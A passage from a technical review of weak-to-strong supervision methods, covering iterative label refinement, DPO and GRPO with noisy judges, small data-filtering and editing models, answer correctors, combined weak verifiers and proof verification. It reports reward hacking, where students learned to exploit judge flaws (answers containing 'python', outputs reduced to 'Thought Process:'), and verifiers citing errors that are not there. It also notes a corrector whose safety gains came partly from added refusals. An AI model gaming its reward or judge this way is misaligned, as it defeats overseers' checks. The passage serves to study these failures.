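To test whether the methods worked beyond the chat data, the researchers applied two of them to mathematics and coding. They allowed the agents' settings to change but not the methods themselves. The best method on chat worked for both. Its lower PGR, 0.47 on coding, was still twice the human baseline, according to Anthropic. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. Wen and colleagues attribute this failure to the method's heavy reliance on the student's untrained predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

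The test on Claude Sonnet 4 used Anthropic's training systems and a dataset of preferences about helpful chat responses. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls the method tested the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as the EM posterior, which had reached 0.78 on chat. The test therefore gives no direct evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

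According to Wen and colleagues, the strong model corrected few labels because it only slightly preferred one response over the other. Under the noisy-reading model, if the teacher's rates are 0.7 and 0.3, the correction overturns the teacher's choice only when the strong model gives the other response a probability above 0.7. If the strong model's probabilities stay between 0.45 and 0.55, every corrected label favors the same response as the original.

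Weak margins also make the error rates hard to estimate. In the earlier example, the teacher picked A 66% of the time in one group of pairs and 34% in the other. With priors of 0.55 and 0.45, those figures would be 52% and 48%, and a little noise could hide the difference.

The researchers suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, and that the method itself may be sound. They asked for a single-token answer, "A" or "B". They did not try letting the model reason before answering, or comparing the probabilities it assigned to the full text of each response. Either might have produced a more informative prior.

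Later work with automated researchers has had more success on larger models, though on a different problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as deception and flattery, as measured by public benchmarks. The gains carried over to benchmarks the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Most of the agents' methods built training data from the target model's own outputs and had no weak teacher's labels to correct.

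## Replacing labels when a weak judge prefers the new one

Corrected probabilities suit labels from a short list, such as "yes" and "no". A worked solution or a database query could take countless forms, too many to list and assign probabilities to. Iterative label refinement (ILR), which Ye and colleagues introduced in January 2025, handles these longer labels by having the strong student write a second answer and a weak judge choose between the two. ILR is unrelated to the similarly named method of Asano and colleagues.

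### One round of refinement

The process starts from a set of questions with weak answers, written by a small model or by people in a hurry. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the data into two equal halves.
2. Fine-tune two copies of the strong pretrained model, one on each half.
3. Have each copy answer the questions in the half it has not seen. These answers are the proposals.
4. Have the judge compare each proposal with the current label for the same question.
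5. Replace the label if the judge prefers the proposal, but change no more than a share α of all labels. If the judge accepts more proposals than that, use the ones it was most confident about.

The next round starts from the updated data. After the last round, the method trains the strong pretrained model from scratch on the whole refined set.

As in the epiplexity method, the split keeps a model from relabelling the examples it was trained on. Otherwise the judge would often compare two labels that contain the same mistake.

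The method uses a judge because recognising a good answer is usually easier than writing one. When the judge is a small model, it receives only proposals that differ clearly from the label. For mathematics this means a different final answer, and for database queries a different result when the query runs.

The cap α keeps the data from changing too quickly and limits replacements to those the judge is most confident about. Ye and colleagues set it to 0.15 in all their experiments, so at most 150 of 1,000 labels can change per round.

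Starting each round from the pretrained model prevents a student's learned errors from carrying over directly to the next student. Those errors can survive only in labels that have not been replaced. However, each round takes about as much computation as an ordinary fine-tuning run, because it includes two training runs, each on half the data.

### Why direct preference optimisation (DPO) fails with a weak judge

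Developers more often use comparisons to train the model itself, for example with DPO, which starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same question x, it minimises

loss = −log σ(β · [log(p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))])

Here p₀ is the starting model, p is the model in training, and σ converts any number to a number between 0 and 1. The term in square brackets measures how far the model has shifted toward the preferred answer since the start. A larger constant β keeps the model closer to its starting point, because a smaller shift is enough to bring σ close to 1. To bring σ to 0.9 with β = 3, the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's only has to grow to about twice its starting value. With β = 0.3, it has to grow to about 1,500 times that value.

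Ye and colleagues ran DPO in rounds. In each round the current model wrote two answers to every question, the weak judge picked one, and the model trained on the result. With a judge that always chose the better answer, a small β worked best because the model had a lot to unlearn and a small β let it move further from its starting point. The same freedom made the model worse when the judge was weak, because the model overoptimised for the judge's preferences, including ones unrelated to correctness. Only a large β gave any improvement, but it kept the model close to the starting model, which had learned the errors in the weak answers.

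To find out whether the comparisons or the starting model caused the failure, the researchers ran DPO on GSM8K with a perfect judge. Accuracy improved both when the model had first trained on all the weak answers and when it had trained only on the correct ones, so DPO can work from a poor starting model if the judge is good. Neither test covers a good starting model with a weak judge, where a strong pull toward the starting model would do less harm.

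ILR changes the model more than DPO does, even after one round, and has no setting that ties the model to an earlier one. It instead limits the judge's influence by training the student only to imitate the labels kept after the comparison, not to produce outputs the judge prefers.

### Results with small models as supervisors

In the main experiments, two copies of one small pretrained model provided the supervision. One was trained on gold answers and wrote the weak labels, and the other learned to judge. BIRD is a set of questions to translate into database queries. SaferPaca mixes ordinary instructions with unsafe ones that the model should refuse, and GPT-4o scored the answers by comparing each with a reference answer. The last column gives the approximate range of both methods' scores over all rounds, in percent.

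| Task | Weak model | Strong student | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | 35–39 |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B | 66–72 |
| BIRD | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B | 36–44 |
| SaferPaca | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | 59–67 |

ILR outperformed DPO in all four settings, by a few points. DPO improved little or not at all on weak training and sometimes made results worse. On GSM8K, ILR helped the 70-billion-parameter student more than the smaller one, which is encouraging for a method intended for more capable models, although the larger student was also paired with a larger weak model.

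Most of the remaining shortfall seems to come from the judge. On GSM8K with Mistral 7B, label accuracy rose steadily over the rounds with the weak judge, but with a perfect judge it approached or passed the accuracy of a student trained on gold labels. So the strong model could write much better labels than the weak judge selected.

The weak judge was trained on pairs of answers, one gold and one from a partly trained version of the weak teacher, so ILR in this form needs gold answers for part of the task. During refinement, the judge instead compared answers from the fully trained teacher with answers from a stronger model. The judge and the teacher also shared the same pretraining, so the judge may have overlooked mistakes that the teacher tends to make.

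As a control, Ye and colleagues replaced the same share of labels in each round without a judge, and the students got worse. They suggest that the cause may be model collapse, in which models deteriorate when trained on uncurated model output. Unlike the rewriting methods, ILR therefore needs its judge.

### The study with time-limited people

A small model may not make the same mistakes as a person, so Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with paid workers writing and judging the answers. The workers answered 1,000 instructions from the Alpaca dataset under a time limit, and workers then compared answers in two rounds of refinement. The student was Llama 3 70B.

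The workers' answers were much shorter than GPT-4's answers to the same kind of instruction, and some were wrong. One worker, asked to explain the machine learning method "random forest", described a forest in nature that does not appear on maps. The judge chose the model's correct explanation.

ILR raised the student's AlpacaEval score, as judged by GPT-4o, more than DPO did. DPO levelled off at all four values of β the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 1, so a poor choice of β is unlikely to explain the difference. All the scores were between about 40% and 50%.

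In about 20% of comparisons, workers preferred the model's answer with at least moderate confidence. Over 1,000 comparisons, that is about 200 answers, more than the cap of 150, so the first round could take all its replacements from these more confident judgements. In the second round, workers chose new answers less often, and in general they were more confident when choosing an answer written by a person. Ye and colleagues suggest that the strong model may not be good enough to write a better answer consistently, or that its answers may be becoming too complex for hurried workers to assess. The second possibility would be more concerning, because the problem would get worse as models improve.

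The researchers acknowledge that the task was within human ability and that they used the time limit to produce errors. People who lack time make slips and leave things out, whereas people who lack the knowledge may be confidently wrong about the same point in every answer, and would have the same misconception when comparing answers.

### How accurate the judge has to be

Ye and colleagues write that the labels will become more accurate as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. The following calculation, which is not from their paper, shows that this holds only if the proposals are at least as accurate as the labels they might replace.

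Suppose that an old label is correct with probability a and a proposal with probability b, and that their errors are independent. Both are correct with probability ab, and the judge's choice then makes no difference. Exactly one is correct with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a), or a + b − 2ab. If the judge picks the correct one with probability q, the accuracy after the comparison is

new accuracy = ab + q(a + b − 2ab)

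For q = 0.5 this reduces to (a + b) / 2, the average of the two accuracies. With old labels at 60% and proposals at 50%, a judge that guesses lowers accuracy to 55%, and one that is right 55% of the time still lowers it to 57.5%. To break even, the judge must be right 60% of the time. In general, accuracy rises only if

q > a(1 − b) / (a + b − 2ab)

| Old labels correct | Proposals correct | Judge must exceed |
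|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 31% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 60% | 73% |
| 90% | 60% | 86% |

The cap α changes the size of the gain or loss but not the break-even point. With the cap, q is the judge's accuracy on its confident choices. The cap is useful because a judge that is right 58% of the time overall may be right 75% of the time when it is confident.

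The old labels and the proposals rarely have independent errors, because the student learned from labels of the same kind. Let m be the share of questions on which only the old label is correct, and n the share on which only the proposal is. Whatever the pattern of errors, the judge's accuracy has to exceed m / (m + n). If the old labels are 60% accurate and the proposals 50%, independent errors give m = 0.30 and n = 0.20, so the threshold is 60%. If the two fail more often on the same questions, so that m = 0.15 and n = 0.05, the threshold rises to 75%. It rises because shared errors leave fewer labels for the proposals to correct, while the gap in accuracy stays the same.

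Ye and colleagues have reason to expect the proposals to be better than the current labels at first, since their students outperformed the weak teachers on new questions in every setting. But the models that write the proposals were trained on only half the data. The labels also improve each round, and if the proposals don't improve as much, the judge has to be more accurate than before to avoid making the labels worse.

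The control without a judge is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. Replacing labels at random changes their accuracy in proportion to b − a, so the labels would have improved if the proposals had been more accurate in every round. The students became worse, so either the proposals were less accurate than the existing labels in some rounds, or replacing labels without a judge damaged something other than accuracy, such as the variety of the answers. Measuring a, b and q separately in each round would distinguish these explanations.

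### Making better use of weak preferences

Later work suggests that DPO's failure depends partly on how it uses the comparisons. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* weights each comparison by how confident the weak model was about it. According to the project page, *CW PO* (2026), the weak model learns from a set of human preferences and then labels the remaining pairs. With human annotations for 20% of the data, the method did better than standard DPO with annotations for all of it.

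This result does not directly contradict the earlier one, because the weak model labels existing pairs, whereas the judge in Ye and colleagues' experiments had to assess new answers from a model that was changing in response to its choices. The benchmark was also human preference, which is noisy, rather than a gold label. But the result does raise a question about the comparison between ILR and DPO, because ILR keeps only the judge's most confident decisions, while standard DPO gives every comparison equal weight. Some of ILR's advantage could therefore come from this selection, and restricting DPO to the same confident comparisons would make the test fairer.

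*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) weights human comparisons by their consistency. With Llama-3-Instruct, this raised DPO's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. The gain is similar to ILR's gains, though the feedback came from people and the starting model had not been trained on weak answers.

### Reinforcement learning in place of DPO

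No published study appears to have repeated the ILR experiments with reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The closest evidence comes from research on reinforcement learning with faulty rewards, most of which uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of answers to each question, a judge gives each a reward of 0 or 1, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

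Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculated what happens when the judge accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. The result depends on J = t − f. In a simplified model of training, the share p of wrong answers to a question changes at the rate

−η · (J / s) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, nothing systematic happens, and if it is negative, they take over. When every answer is wrong (p = 1), the rate is zero whatever the judge does, because there is no correct answer to reinforce. Training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs, with artificial errors in the rewards, reproduced the change of direction at J = 0.

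This threshold is easier to meet than the one for replacing labels. Suppose the same judge scores one correct and one wrong answer, and breaks ties with a coin flip. The judge picks the correct answer with probability q = (1 + J) / 2, so J > 0 is equivalent to q > 0.5. Picking the correct answer more than half the time is therefore the right condition for GRPO, which compares a model's answers only with each other. ILR compares them with existing labels, which may be better. If 60% of the labels and 50% of the proposals were correct, J would have to exceed 0.2 for replacement to improve the labels.

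The simplified model also predicts that a noisy judge slows learning but doesn't change the final accuracy. Real training stops before reaching that accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, includes results from Rad and colleagues, in which accuracy reached 20.8% with a perfect judge. At J = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when the judge's errors were mostly rejecting correct programs and 14.6% when they were mostly accepting wrong ones.

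The survey's main conclusion is that the type of error matters more than how often errors occur. Random errors mostly delay learning, but a model can learn to trigger consistent ones. In one arithmetic experiment, the reward program accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another experiment, a language model judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning, and by the end 94% of the student's outputs consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:". This is a more extreme form of the overoptimisation that Ye and colleagues saw with DPO.

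The judge may also get worse as the student improves. In one study in the survey, a judge without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. If it accepted 80% of correct answers from both, for example, J would fall from 0.48 to −0.03, and training would start to make the student worse. ILR's judge could decline in the same way, because ILR's proposals also come from an improving model. ILR should be slower to exploit a flaw in the judge, since the models that write its proposals are trained to imitate labels rather than to maximise the judge's approval. But if the judge favoured longer answers, for instance, each replacement could still add that bias to the data.

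#### Replacing labels during reinforcement learning

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) brought label replacement into GRPO with a method called online label refinement, which uses no judge. In each pass through the data, the model answers every problem several times, and the method records the most common answer and its share of the attempts. After the first few passes, this answer replaces the label if its share has been rising and it has been the most common answer in more passes than any other.

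The idea relies on right answers to mislabelled problems becoming more common early in training, even though they earn no reward. This happens because problems with correct labels teach the model skills that also help with the mislabelled ones. The supporting proof assumes that, from the start, the model assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong label.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, some of which they gave wrong labels. In one version, the wrong labels were strings the model would almost never write and could not learn to imitate. In the other, they were wrong answers the model had produced itself. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent. Before this training, the model scored 24.8%.

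| Wrong labels | Unlikely answers: GRPO | With replacement | Model's own errors: GRPO | With replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Replacing labels helped in every case, though the gains varied so irregularly that chance probably contributed. When 50% of the labels were wrong, more than 90% of the answers the method selected were correct, and dropping either condition lowered this share by about 20 points. Ignoring the labels and rewarding the most common answer from the start gave only 36.9%, so the labels helped even when half of them were wrong. But when the model's own errors made up 90% of the labels, the method only returned the model to its untrained level.

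These labels were wrong on randomly chosen problems. A weak teacher is more likely to fail on a whole type of problem, leaving few correctly labelled examples of that type to learn from. If the student makes the same mistake consistently, its most common answer will be wrong, stable and perhaps increasingly frequent, which satisfies both conditions. *DE-Venus* (2026), a training framework with several methods for revising labels during reinforcement learning, also uses other evidence. One of its methods accepts an unlabelled problem only if the model's progress on it resembles its progress on problems with known answers.

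#### Imitation or reinforcement

Even with a reliable judge, ILR may not make the best use of the judge's decisions, because the student learns only by imitating the chosen answers. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers. On one set of problems, GRPO scored 10.9 points higher. Three rounds of fine-tuning, each with fresh answers from the latest model, recovered only 3.2 of those points. The experiment covered one base model and one family of artificial tasks. Its rewards were reliable, and DPO also worked for Ye and colleagues under that condition.

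The results of reinforcement learning also depend on the fine-tuning that comes before it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* found that, with noisy rewards, Llama models quickly memorised their training problems and improved little on new ones. Fine-tuning Llama3.2-3B-Base on written-out reasoning beforehand let it learn useful skills from the same rewards, but fine-tuning it on final solutions to the same problems did not. ILR could help at this earlier stage by improving the worked answers used for fine-tuning, though a judge that relies mainly on the final answer would do little to improve the reasoning that leads to it.

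## Small specialised models that clean, edit or check data for larger ones

In iterative label refinement, the weak judge only has to compare two answers, which is usually easier than writing one. Checking or cleaning training data can also be easier than the task the data is for. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes trial and error, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. A model can recognise a cookie notice in the middle of an article on enzymes without knowing any biochemistry.

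The damage a mistake does also depends on the model's task. A model that writes new answers can add false statements to the data. A model that only selects examples or deletes text writes no statements of its own, though it may discard a good example or remove a useful sentence.

Small models suit this work because pretraining datasets can contain trillions of tokens, and running a large model on all of them would cost too much. Pretraining text has no separate labels, but each token is the training target for the text before it, so deleting an advertisement removes poor targets. Most of the small models described here were trained with supervision from people or much larger models, so they extend strong supervision to more data but don't remove the need for it.

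### Selecting images and web pages

Trust functions select among a teacher's answers, but a small model can also select from raw web data. The best-documented case uses CLIP, a type of model that converts images and captions into lists of numbers and is trained to make the lists similar when an image and a caption belong together. Many captions on the web have little to do with their images. A trained CLIP model can find these by measuring how similar the two lists are for each pair, and a filter drops the pairs that score below a threshold.

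In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) trained a small CLIP model to filter training data. They trained it first on 357 million image-text pairs whose captions people had verified, then on three standard research datasets. They used it to score 12.8 billion pairs from the web and kept the highest-scoring 15%, about two billion. Training the filter took less than a fiftieth of the compute used to train the final models.

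A larger CLIP model trained on the selected pairs reached 81.4% on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, compared with 79.2% when trained on DataComp-1B, the best earlier selection from the same pool. The gap was smaller on the average of 38 benchmarks, at 66.9% against 66.3%. The ImageNet comparison favours the new filter because ImageNet was one of three research datasets used in the last stage of the filter's training. In a smaller experiment, that stage raised the final model's ImageNet accuracy by 5.4 points but its average by only 1.0.

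The study found that a model's accuracy poorly predicts how well it filters data. One model scored about 30 points lower on ImageNet than OpenAI's CLIP models but selected equally good data. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) also found that a stronger model than CLIP was not a better filter.

The quality of the filter's own training data mattered much more. Fang and colleagues started with ten million clean pairs and gradually replaced them with unfiltered ones. The filter's ImageNet accuracy declined steadily, but once even a small share of the clean pairs had been replaced, the data it selected was only slightly better than unfiltered data. This is probably because a filter trained on mismatched captions learns to treat them as normal.

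Clean data was also more useful for training the filter than for training the final model. A model trained on the verified pairs and data selected by an older filter reached 77.4% on ImageNet, while a model trained only on data selected by the new filter reached 81.4%. Adding the verified pairs to the new filter's selection did not improve the result.

For text, a common approach is to have a large model grade a sample of web pages and train a small model to predict the grades. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes using this approach for a German-first language model with 2.7 billion parameters. A 24-billion-parameter model graded the educational value of sample pages from 0 to 5. A linear regression then predicted grades for the whole dataset from embeddings, lists of numbers that a small model computes to summarise each text. Discarding pages graded below 2 improved results, but raising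 the threshold beyond 3 did not, similar to what happens when mathematics problems are filtered too strictly. The developers also had pages just below the threshold rephrased instead of discarding them.

Even a small classifier can be too slow. For *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish language model, the developers had a large model grade about 6,000 documents. A fast word-based classifier trained on these grades was right only about 54% of the time. A slower neural network predicted the exact grade 70.7% of the time and came within one grade 93.9% of the time, but it processed only about 96 documents per second. The developers therefore trained a new fast classifier on the network's 480,000 decisions to keep or discard documents. On new text, this classifier agreed with the network 94.4% of the time and was about 90 times as fast. Because the network itself makes mistakes, the share of correct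 decisions may be lower than 94.4%.

*TBDFiltering* (2026) tested such selection at a larger scale by training Gemma 3 models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens of filtered web text. These models did significantly better on eight tasks than models trained on a random sample. The filter also did better than the one that produced FineWeb-Edu, a widely used dataset of educational web pages, but the comparison is inconclusive because the two filters relied on grades from different large models.

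### Editing web text with small programs

A filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even when a good article is surrounded by menus and advertisements. A model that edits pages can remove just the menus and advertisements. Having a language model rewrite every page would be slow, because it would have to produce about as much text as it read. It might also change the content.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Every Example*, avoid both problems with ProX, a method in which a small model writes editing commands instead of text. It works in three steps:

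1. One copy of the model reads a document and writes a command to keep it or drop it.
2. Another copy reads the remaining documents in chunks. It can delete a range of lines, replace one string with another, or leave the chunk unchanged.
3. An ordinary Python program carries out the commands.

To delete 30 lines of navigation links, the model writes a command that gives only the numbers of the first and last lines. It learned these commands from examples written by Llama 3 models, which are much larger.

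The researchers made editors with about 0.3, 0.7 and 1.7 billion parameters and trained new models on the text that each had edited. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the original text averaged 43.4% on ten benchmarks. Training on edited text raised the average to 46.0% with the smallest editor, 46.2% with the middle one and 45.7% with the largest. An editor about a fifth the size of the model being trained was therefore as useful as one of equal size. However, the smallest editor kept 23% of the tokens, compared with 29% for the largest, which could matter when text is scarce.

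The size gap between the editors and the model being trained was greater in mathematics. Zhou and colleagues adapted their smallest editors to OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and continued training Mistral 7B on the edited pages. Its average score on nine mathematics benchmarks rose from 51.6% to 59.2%, compared with 54.8% after training on the same number of tokens from the original pages. Editing therefore accounts for 4.4 points of the paper's headline 7.6-point gain, and the rest comes from the additional training on mathematics. In tests on a smaller model, hand-written cleaning rules gave worse results than no cleaning.

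Editing the training data saved more computation for the larger student model. To reach a given accuracy, the 1.7-billion-parameter model needed 42% less computation than usual, and the 0.7-billion-parameter model needed 6% less. These figures account for the computation used for editing, but not for pretraining the editor.

Two later methods keep the commands but change how the editor learns them. In *RefineX*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that large models are unreliable at writing editing commands directly. They had Qwen2.5-72B rewrite nearly five million documents in full, then used an algorithm to find the smallest set of changes that turns each original into its rewrite. They kept only the deletions, because insertions and replacements may reflect the large model's stylistic preferences. They then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter editor on about two million of the resulting examples.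 Because this editor can only delete text, it cannot invent anything, but it also leaves spelling mistakes uncorrected.

*UltraX* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that deletion alone can leave broken passages, since a repair often requires removing one phrase and adding another. Its editor can therefore insert lines as well as delete and replace. In tests on five datasets, one-billion-parameter students trained on its edited text had the highest average score on each, with relative gains of more than 2% on several. On a score of 45%, a relative gain of 2% is 0.9 points. Insertion also brings back some of the risk that Bi and colleagues wanted to avoid, because a small model is writing text that a larger one will learn from.

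Both studies provide less evidence than ProX about whether small models can help much larger ones. The largest student in the RefineX experiments had 750 million parameters, only slightly more than the model that edited its training data.

### Correcting a larger model's answers

An editor can also work on answers instead of web pages. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained models with 2 to 13 billion parameters to read a question and an answer and write a better answer. The training loss is

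loss = −log p(corrected answer | question, original answer)

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the original answer added to the input. The researchers first trained the corrector to copy answers unchanged, so that it would tend to leave good material alone from the start. They then trained it on corrections from GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators.

Aligner is mainly used to correct a larger model's answers without training that model, but an appendix tests whether the corrected answers also work as training labels. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and DPO treated the corrected answer as the preferred one and the original as the rejected one, so the preferences came from the corrector rather than from humans. The scores below are wins minus losses against the student's original version, as a percentage of all comparisons.

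| Student | Corrector | Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca2-13B | 7B | SFT | +28.4 | +59.6 |
| Alpaca2-13B | 7B | RLHF | +21.6 | +43.9 |
| Alpaca2-13B | 7B | DPO | −9.6 | +68.4 |
| Alpaca2-70B | 13B | SFT | +8.2 | +61.6 |

Harmlessness improved much more than helpfulness, partly because a model can become safer by refusing more requests. Ji and colleagues attribute the loss of helpfulness to cautious answers with little information.

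It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the weak model, because the corrector learned from GPT-4, which was far stronger than any of the students, and the comparison doesn't include a 70-billion-parameter student trained directly on GPT-4's corrections. According to the notes to the results, Alpaca-7B wrote the original answers. If so, the larger students learned from corrections to a smaller model's answers, not their own. A successor, *Stream Aligner* (2025), corrects each sentence before the larger model writes the next one.

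### Combining weak verifiers

A verifier checks whether an answer is correct without producing one itself. If the verifier is reliable, a model can attempt a question many times and keep an answer that passes. Reliable verifiers exist for computer-checked proofs but not for most other tasks, where researchers usually substitute reward models or language models prompted to act as judges.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combine many such substitutes in a system called Weaver. It turns every verifier's score into a yes or no, discards the least informative verifiers, and estimates how often each of the others approves correct and wrong answers. As in Dawid and Skene's procedure, the estimates come from how often verifiers agree, not from gold labels. If Y = 1 means that an answer is correct, the probability that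 verifiers i and j both approve is

P(both approve) = P(i approves | Y=1) · P(j approves | Y=1) · P(Y=1) + P(i approves | Y=0) · P(j approves | Y=0) · P(Y=0)

Suppose half of all answers are correct. One verifier approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and another approves 70% and 50%. Both then approve 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 39% of answers. Weaver can measure this 39%, and it searches for approval rates that reproduce it and the matching figures for every other pair of verifiers. It needs gold labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate the overall share of correct answers.

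Bayes' rule then weights the votes. If the first verifier approves an answer and the second rejects it, a simple count gives a tie. The weighted odds are (0.9 / 0.3) × (0.3 / 0.5) = 1.8, so the probability that the answer is correct is 64%.

In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B answered each question 100 times, and 33 verifiers with up to 72 billion parameters judged the answers. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

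| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First attempt | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Highest-ranked reward model | 72.7% |
| Unweighted average of ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

The unweighted average did worse than the single reward model, so the improvement came from weighting the verifiers, not just from using several. When an eight-billion-parameter model wrote the answers and the verifiers were no larger, Weaver reached 70.0%, close to the 71.6% that the 70-billion-parameter model reached by choosing its most common answer.

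The researchers also trained a 400-million-parameter verifier to predict Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and reduced the computation for verification by 99.97%. The detailed results come from training on 80% of GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and testing on the other 20%. They therefore don't show whether a verifier this small would work on a different kind of question.

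Weaver assumes that verifiers make mistakes independently, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less because the verifiers' biases on hard questions were correlated. One refinement groups questions by the observed ratio of correct to wrong answers. Measuring that ratio directly would require the gold labels that Weaver is designed to avoid needing.

All these experiments measure how well Weaver chooses an answer, and none trains the model that wrote it. They show that weak verifiers can pick much better labels than a majority vote can, but the researchers leave training on those labels for future work.

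### Automated labelling of mathematical proofs

Automated checking has gone further in mathematics, where it has replaced human annotators during training. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language. The verifier is specialised but large, as it is built on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which has more than 600 billion parameters. The model that writes the proofs starts from the same weights, so the work does not show how a weak model can supervise a strong one.

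The process began with human labels. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor gaps and 0 for fatal errors. The verifier learned through reinforcement learning to write an analysis and a score, with the reward

reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

A verifier rewarded for scoring proofs correctly can still earn that reward when it gives a bad proof the right score but describes errors that are not in it. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. They trained it on experts' scores of the verifier's analyses. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, and did not change the accuracy of the proof scores.

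The verifier's scores then served as the reward for training the proof writer. As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, and experts needed more and more time to label new proofs for the verifier to learn from. The researchers first gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses to work from, and later automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times, independently.
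2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem, also several times. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses give the proof the lowest score that any analysis gave it, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a valid problem, the label is 1.
5. Proofs that fit neither case go to experts or out of the dataset.

Repeating the analysis helps because one attempt may find an error that another misses. If each analysis has a 20% chance of finding a particular error, 16 independent analyses have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. More analyses also produce more false alarms, so the meta-verifier has to confirm the reported errors. Neither repetition nor confirmation helps with an error that the verifier misses every time.

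In the last two rounds of training, this procedure supplied all the labels. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, though the main text gives no figure. The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Expert mathematicians assessed these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own verifier. Achieving them took a large amount of computation at test time, with 64 candidate proofs per problem and up to 16 rounds of revision.

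### Learning from the difference between two weak models

The other methods in this section try to find or produce good training targets, but delta learning uses pairs of answers in which even the better one may be worse than what the student could write. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes that a student can still improve through preference training on such pairs, because it learns from the difference between the answers rather than the quality of either one.

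They first tested this with a feature that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B used 5.9 on average.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation moved the model toward three headings, but preference training taught it that more headings were better. A weakness of the method is that the pairs show which direction to move in but not where to stop. The model ended up with 81 headings, turning nearly every word into one.

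The main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with eight billion parameters that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. In the original recipe, GPT-4o chooses among answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters. Geng and colleagues instead used answers from two small models of the same family and always marked the answer from the larger of the two as preferred. Tülu-3-8B-SFT averaged 57.2% on 11 benchmarks before direct preference optimization (DPO).

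| Preferred over rejected | Average of the preferred model | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

On average, data from the best pair of small models worked as well as the original data. However, Qwen models are unusually good at mathematics, which can't be seen from the averages. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1% on MATH when the student scored 31.2%, so on that benchmark the preferred answers came from a much better model. GSM8K is better evidence that a weaker model can improve a stronger one, because Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 66.2% there and the student scored 76.0%. Training the student to prefer the 1.5B model's answers to the 0.5B model's still raised its score to 79.8%.

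#### Why the difference can point the right way

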